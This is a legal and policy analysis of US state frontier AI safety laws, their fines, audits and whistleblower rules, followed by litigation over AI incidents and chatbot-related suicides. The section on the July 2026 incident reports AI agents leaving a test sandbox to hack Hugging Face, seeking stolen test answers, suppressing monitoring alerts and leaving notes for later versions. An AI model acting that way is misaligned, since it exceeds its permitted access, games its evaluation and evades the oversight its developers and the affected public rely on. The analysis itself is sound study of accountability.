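From January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general has most of the evidence needed for a case.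 But the audit covers only whether the developer kept its promises, not whether they were good enough.

The other two states considered audits and dropped them. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, required an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the 2026 amendment removed the requirement. California's legislators deleted a plan for audits starting in 2030.

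California relies more on employees. If staff who work on critical safety risks tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. An employee who is punished can sue, ask for a quick injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

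Illinois has similar rules, but its Act doesn't list retaliation as a punishable violation or create a right to sue. An employee there would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's statute has no whistleblower provisions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
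| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with a right to sue | No | Yes, with no new right to sue |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue over the safety duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Thirteen minutes of revenue

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, skipping the audit is also a violation. Victims can't sue for breach of these duties as such.

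The main penalty sections cover only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million of revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under these statutes if it hides one. The omission is odd because smaller companies are also the most likely to be unable to pay court-ordered damages.

For the largest companies the fines are tiny. The Next Web, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), reported OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. That quarter had 132,480 minutes, so

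$1 million ÷ ($10 billion ÷ 132,480 minutes) ≈ 13 minutes

Once all three laws are fully in force, each state could fine OpenAI for the same breach, for a total of $3 million the first time and $7 million after that. OpenAI takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes, while a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold needs more than 17 hours to take in $1 million. A flat cap therefore has the least effect on the richest developers, which may well be training the most dangerous models.

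The size of the fine matters less if the duty is cheap to perform. Filing a report costs far less than $1 million, so even a modest chance of a fine could persuade a developer to file a routine report, though it could not get Pellam to spend $32 million on security. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way of building the evidence for later regulation, and a small fine suits that purpose better than it suits making developers pay for expensive security. But a developer might pay much more than $1 million to keep an embarrassing incident secret.

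Defenders of the laws can also argue that other consequences of enforcement deter companies more than the fine does. A public accusation by an attorney general could scare away customers and investors. A lawsuit would also lead to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and internal emails could damage a company more than the fine. When regulators fined one American paper mill, other mills cut their pollution too, so a single successful case might influence the whole AI industry.

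An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could matter more than any fine. The suspension of Cruise's permits cost the company far more than its fines did. But none of the three penalty sections lets the attorney general seek an injunction over the safety duties. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so California's attorney general might use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. New York's attorney general has a similar power over repeated illegal conduct. A court would still have to be willing to halt a model's release under a law that mainly requires disclosure.

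### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune, 10 February). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

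OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had not found that ability when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous at all. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

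SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. If a judge preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a defence to that violation, though it might reduce the fine, which depends on severity.

#### Do the laws reward vague promises?

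A developer could avoid this kind of dispute by promising less. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, whereas it is easy to prove that a company broke a promise to run a named test before every release and to delay the model if it failed. A developer can also change a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

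There are some limits on how vague a framework can be. It has to address all ten topics, and if it barely covers one, it might not be a "compliant document". Failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation. This should be easier to argue in New York, which requires detail. Weakening a published promise is also more visible to journalists, rivals and employees than ignoring an internal policy.

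The low cap probably limits how much developers weaken their safety plans, since few would rewrite a plan to avoid a $1 million fine. If the fine for a broken promise were $400 million, their lawyers would remove every promise they could, unless the legislature or an agency also set minimum standards. Larger fines therefore work best alongside such standards.

### What SB 1047 would have done

California's legislature had already passed a bill with such rules, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable steps to prevent that. The bill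 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required independent audits and created a state board to issue guidance.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If Pellam had spent $500 million on computing power, its first fine could have reached $50 million. That is more than the precaution's $32 million cost, but it would have deterred Pellam only if officials caught at least 64% of breaches. Audits might have brought the detection rate closer to that level.

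SB 1047 would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt. Its penalties could have applied when a model posed an imminent risk to public safety, and the attorney general could have sought injunctions as well as compensatory and punitive damages. The bill therefore combined regulation, penalties and damages, although the attorney general, not the victims, would have brought these cases.

Some supporters wanted the bill to go further. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argued of an earlier draft that penalties should depend on how dangerous a model was rather than its training cost, since the two may be only weakly related. Weil also worried that developers would focus on what they had to do to comply. It is very hard to prove that a developer's precautions were inadequate when nobody has yet thought of better ones.

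Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also thought it applied strict standards to basic, low-risk uses. He appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 followed. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues, so it addresses his second objection better than his first.

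SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the board and the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions and damages. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a "weaker sequel". Legislators weakened it further before it passed, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York later made similar cuts to its RAISE Act, whose maximum fines had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Still, SB 53 became law, and two large states have copied much of it.

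### Frameworks as evidence in damages suits

These statutes may have more effect through damages than through fines. All three leave other legal duties and remedies intact, so a developer that complies can still be sued for negligence. Legislators in California and New York also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which suggests they did not think publishing a framework was enough.

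Suppose Pellam had promised in its framework to test every new model for its ability to write self-spreading malware. The frozen-food company could show the jury that promise after the worm. Pellam could hardly argue that malware was unforeseeable, since it had named the danger itself. It would also struggle to argue that the test was too expensive, since it had already judged the test worth running. The framework would therefore be evidence from Pellam itself about both sides of the B < P × L comparison.

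The company could go further and argue negligence per se, because Pellam violated a safety statute, SB 53, when it broke its framework. Pellam would reply, as the shipowner did in *Gorris*, that the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm, in this case catastrophes rather than $40 million losses. It could add that California's legislature left it to Pellam to decide whether this test was worthwhile. A court might therefore treat the broken promise as strong but not conclusive evidence of negligence.

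If Pellam had promised no test but its main rivals had, the victim could use the rivals' frameworks to show an industry custom. Before these laws, showing this might have required months of requests for confidential documents. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which makes voluntary standards such as NIST's easier to use in court.

A weak custom could help Pellam in the same way, if Pellam could show that nobody else ran the test. But American courts don't let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For similar reasons, Pellam would get limited credit for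 following a framework it wrote itself and that no regulator had judged sufficient.

A published promise might also support a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a task to protect others and does it carelessly. Plaintiffs have begun to make this claim against AI developers. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, includes it, along with a claim of negligence under California's business code. That code contains SB 53's safety duties but also many other statutes, so the second claim may not be based on SB 53.

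New York's Act expressly lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, so Pellam could still blame the criminal.

Damages give developers a much stronger reason than fines to keep their promises vague. If Pellam breaks a promise, it risks a $1 million fine from the attorney general, but $40 million in damages to the frozen-food company. Courts have faced this problem with hospital protocols and railway rulebooks. Many courts let jurors see a company's internal rules but tell them that breaking a rule is not automatically negligent, so that a company isn't punished for setting itself a higher standard than the law requires.

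## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an internal test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. To measure how well its agents could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and nobody had told them to attack another company. They seem to have been looking for the answers to their test.

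Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, which had not noticed the attack during it, said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a technical report that the company published in August. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

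Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the financial damage appears to have been small. But OpenAI had lost control of its models, and the next loss of control could be worse. Officials therefore had to decide what the law could do about a danger that had so far caused little harm.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force in July, though New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the incident with the definition's four categories and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

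| Reportable category | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

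The dispute over the fourth category has three parts, one of which is whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they could find. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The category also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive anybody or attack a real company. Their reading fits the statute's wording better, since the statute excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

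The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena think that an attack with no injuries and limited losses is far from the mass casualties the statute describes. An official could answer that the statute also names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one of the dangers, and that this was a small one. Later evidence may have strengthened that answer. According to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an Associated Press story, California says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

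The definition has a practical flaw whichever reading is right. Before a developer can tell whether it has to report, it must know whether the model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophic risk, which is what officials need the report to find out. Even if a report had been required, it would have told them little, because the statutes require hardly more than a date and a short summary.

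Arnold and Llerena would make developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure. They would let an agency adjust the list as people learn more, and would allow slower, combined reports for less urgent incidents. This seems sensible, because a short confidential report takes little effort. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but that the work was not finished.

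OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and said it had informed the authorities, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the breach. A victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed the attack, and OpenAI would then have had less reason to disclose it.

#### The same question in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report any "serious incident" to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

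The EU definition is broader than the American one because harm to property has to be serious but doesn't have to reach $1 billion. Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. It is unclear whether that is serious harm to property. If the agents had taken personal data, the AI Office could also treat the incident as a breach of fundamental rights.

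OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. The European Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, after the attack. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed is clearer on timing, giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU could share such reports with American officials under confidentiality agreements.

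### Fifteen attorneys general and a subpoena

Attorneys general began to act within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier break-ins, employees' safety concerns and notes that agents had apparently left for later versions of themselves. If OpenAI destroyed such evidence, a court could penalise it in a later lawsuit. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

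None of the 15 represented California, New York or Illinois, so they had no such frontier AI statute to rely on. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

They also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely. OpenAI was free to refuse, since only a court could order it to stop. The request was also risky, because a developer that stops testing for dangerous abilities may release a model without knowing what it can do, which was Pellam's mistake. Officials who want safer models should punish poor containment rather than testing.

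Later in August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported in early September that California was investigating too. Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

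Bonta's office served its own subpoena on 30 September. It says OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But OpenAI also told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to a ChatGPT-written summary of the case in *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of the 80 were necessarily attacks or did any damage, but the investigation revealed a pattern that the reporting law had not.

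### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested the models under strict control, when it had broken its own policies and had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the incident that its agents were getting out.

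The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes other attacks. EconoTimes reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, in May and June. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and suspended new registrations for several days in May. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

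OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says it has published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's objection has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests. If the companies that disclose the most attract the most lawsuits, others may decide to disclose less. However, Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

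#### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance section of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. Neither Smalley nor Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) mentions SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter in the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which generally include any practice that breaks another law. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if Bonta proves this allegation, he could show that OpenAI breached SB 53 and therefore engaged in an unlawful practice.

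Bonta had good reasons to choose the older law. It also covers unfair and deceptive practices, so he can win without proving that OpenAI broke SB 53. It lets a judge issue an injunction, which SB 53's penalty section does not. But its fines are smaller, and it takes 400 violations at $2,500 each to equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

#### What counts as one violation?

The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts.

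| One violation is | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each automated action, rounded down to the nearest thousand | 17,000 | $42.5 million |

The last figure would double from $42.5 million to $85 million if both defendants had to pay. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $42.5 million in a little over nine hours.

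Counting automated actions would be a poor way to set a penalty. An agent that failed thousands of times would cost its developer far more than one that stole everything in ten steps, even though the second is more dangerous. A judge can impose less than $2,500 per violation and must consider how serious the misconduct was, which may prevent the strangest results.

Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people could lead to a larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge counted deceptive communications, such as brochures, rather than injured patients. If a judge found that OpenAI had made a misleading safety promise to a million Californian users, and counted each user as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta would have to prove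 both the deception and the number of people it reached.

#### A public nuisance on the internet

Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and end what he calls a public nuisance. These orders may matter more than the fines.

In California, a public nuisance must be substantial and affect a considerable number of people at once, as a blocked road or a polluted river does. Bonta argues that unsafe tests put anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. A public nuisance claim suits a case like this because the state can ask a judge to remove a danger before it does serious harm, without having to show that anyone has been injured.

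American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That knowledge was essential to the ruling, which may explain why Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing unsafe models. Oklahoma's supreme court took a narrower view in 2021, refusing to treat opioid marketing as a public nuisance and saying the legislature should deal with such problems.

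OpenAI will probably argue that there is no longer a nuisance to end, because it has fixed the weaknesses. Bonta can point to the repeated incidents, including one in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

If Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires, because an order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce. A useful order might require OpenAI to keep complete logs, pay for an outside monitor and stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet. Judges rarely have the expertise to write such rules, so they would rely on expert witnesses or on a settlement between the parties.

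Lawsuits are also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. California's DMV could act against Waymo within a week because Waymo needed a permit. States have no similar way to halt an AI developer's tests quickly, although a judge can issue a temporary injunction during a case if the evidence is strong enough.

#### A second suit under the same law

Four non-profits had sued under the Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants as well as OpenAI. It argues that none of them has a reliable way to control its models, and it asks only for an injunction.

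The non-profits avoid singling out one developer by suing all five. Unlike Bonta, they can use this law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. California's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the practice, but time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. Private plaintiffs also cannot collect civil penalties.

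### Can a company hack somebody by accident?

A person who deliberately did what the agents did would almost certainly have committed a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state carrying out the same intrusion on purpose would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

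Proving intent would be difficult. The Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's hacking statute requires them to act knowingly. Courts judge a company's intent by the intent of the employees who acted for it, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Prosecutors could not easily rely on the agents' own aims, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit a crime.

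The best-known case about a runaway program involved Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the United States. He said he had not meant to do any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the law did not require him to intend the damage. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI intended neither the access nor any damage, so its case lacks the intent that supported Morris's conviction.

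Prosecutors could try to show that somebody at OpenAI knew an attack was practically certain, which criminal law often treats as equivalent to intending it. They might also argue wilful blindness, where a manager suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. Both arguments become more plausible each time a company learns of an escape and does nothing to prevent another. But 80 losses of control among a very large number of test runs would not make an attack during any particular run close to certain. The missed alert in June looks more like carelessness, or at worst recklessness, and neither is enough for the offence of unauthorised access under the federal Act.

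A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence to run a dangerous test recklessly. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that a developer wanted its model to attack anybody, just as they don't have to show that a reckless driver wanted to crash. The offence would need a clear definition of a dangerous test, or it could frighten developers out of testing at all.

Until then, a developer's greatest risk of criminal charges may come from what it does after an incident, as it did for Cruise. If OpenAI's employees lied to federal investigators or destroyed documents to obstruct an investigation, prosecutors could charge them without explaining what an AI agent intended. But Bonta's accusation of obstruction is part of a civil case, and he has not accused OpenAI of a crime.

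### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and it would have unusually good evidence. OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, so Hugging Face would not have to trace them. To prove breach, it could cite OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes "with the benefit of hindsight" that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping a test after the June alert would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm of an uncontrolled cyberattack, so the B < P × L comparison favours Hugging Face.

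The type of loss is a bigger problem. Most of Hugging Face's losses were probably the costs of investigation and repair, and a court might treat those as purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court did not let businesses recover income lost because of a nearby gas leak, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face would reply that the agents took control of its own servers, which is closer to property damage. The duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for AI agents would remove most of this uncertainty, but a court would have to extend it to agents that got out of a test.

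The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an attack if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face could easily meet that threshold, but it would have to prove that the access was intentional, just as a prosecutor would.

Even if Hugging Face won its whole claim, it might not recover much. According to the ChatGPT summary that Hetzscholdt published, Hugging Face's entire security team spent two weeks on repairs. If the team had 20 people who each cost $5,000 a week, that would come to $200,000. Lost business and outside experts would add to the total, but OpenAI could easily pay many times that amount.

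Punitive damages could increase the sum, but in California a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the misconduct. A decision by on-call staff would probably not qualify. If the public knows about only 27 of 80 incidents, potential plaintiffs would learn of roughly one in three. On Polinsky and Shavell's theory, total damages should then be about three times the loss, or $600,000 in this example. This estimate is very rough, because many of the 80 incidents may have had no victim and OpenAI may have notified some victims privately.

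#### Why the victim may never sue

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. It worked with OpenAI on a fuller account of the attack, and information from OpenAI's logs may have been worth more to it than damages. A lawsuit could have ended that cooperation. It would also have let OpenAI's lawyers demand documents about Hugging Face's own security, including any weaknesses it had known about.

The two companies also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms. Hugging Face's business depends on AI developers using its platform, and OpenAI has published models there. A private payment or a promise of future help could suit both sides better than a trial. Hugging Face also does not need to sue soon, because California generally allows three years to sue over damage to personal property.

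A private settlement can compensate the victim, but it sets no precedent for the next company that an escaped agent attacks, and it doesn't show other developers what carelessness costs. Other victims are even less likely to sue. RubyGems is a free service, and an administrator who spends a weekend deleting unwanted packages loses time but very little money. In such cases, Shavell's analysis favours regulation, or a public authority that can sue without waiting for a victim to do so. Bonta's suit may not help the victims, because restitution usually returns money that the defendant took, and OpenAI did not receive what Hugging Face spent on repairs.

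### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model and paused some other work on models in August while it reviewed its safety practices. On 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause lasted until 1 October. It has also strengthened its safeguards and monitoring and created a procedure for identifying and disclosing cases where its agents do not act as instructed. In November it said it now trained its frontier models without live internet access.

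Neither Bonta's lawsuit nor his September subpoena can have caused these pauses. He filed the lawsuit more than six weeks after the second pause ended, and the subpoena arrived five days after OpenAI announced that pause. The earlier letter from the 15 attorneys general may have had some influence. On 3 August they asked OpenAI to stop certain tests, and it held back some model work that month. By then OpenAI also knew that several states were looking for evidence, and fear of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before anyone files one.

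But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act. Its agents had also broken into its own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI would have had to improve its security after that even if nobody sued. Its employees and customers were also worried, and the second pause followed the new incident in September. OpenAI's internal records might show which of these reasons mattered most, and California may obtain some of those records if the case reaches discovery.

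## Chatbot injuries: private lawsuits, state lawsuits and criminal investigation

The Hugging Face attack damaged computers but apparently hurt nobody. Other lawsuits against AI developers concern people who died, or who hurt somebody else, after long conversations with a chatbot. The families are seeking damages, and several state attorneys general are seeking civil penalties. Florida is also considering criminal charges, and California has written safety rules for companion chatbots.

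### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after sending that chatbot his last messages.

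In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer-protection law. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead in her *Order* (2025). At that stage she had to assume Garcia's account of the facts was true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

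The defendants argued that the product liability claims should fail because Character.AI was not a product. Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. A claim about a missing age check clearly concerns defects in the app. A claim about a chatbot's declaration of love is harder to classify, because the declaration is expression but also what the app is designed to produce. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it was an early sign that victims might not have to rely on ordinary negligence, the only kind of tort liability that Ramakrishnan thinks clearly applies to AI developers.

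The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. American courts have usually thrown out lawsuits that blame a song, film or game for a suicide. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to a news report published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced. Some reports went further. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025), written for lawyers, stated that the outputs "are not protected speech", although Conway had left the question open.

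Free-speech advocates disliked the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at this stage of a federal case. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. His *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says that early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope", or that the lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry.

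#### Google's part in the case

Google did not make or run the app. According to Garcia's complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it for safety reasons. They left and founded Character Technologies in 2021. Google then supplied the company with computing power and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its model and rehire the founders.

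Google argued that an investor and service provider is not responsible for what its customer sells. Conway let the claims against Google continue on the theories that it had helped make a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Both theories could matter to any large company that supplies a model or computing power to a small one.

#### The settlement

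Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no terms or admission of liability. The agreement covered five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN story. The settlement took most of the year to complete. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that an Orlando law firm was still claiming a share of the fees in February, and the court dismissed the case only in October.

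The families avoided a trial they might have lost. But no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products and speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with Adam for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

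They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the B < P × L comparison from negligence law favours the Raines, because OpenAI had already paid to detect the danger, and ending the conversation or alerting a human reviewer would have cost little more.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. The last point concerns causation, which is probably the hardest part of the case. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so someone who was merely careless does not have to pay damages for it.

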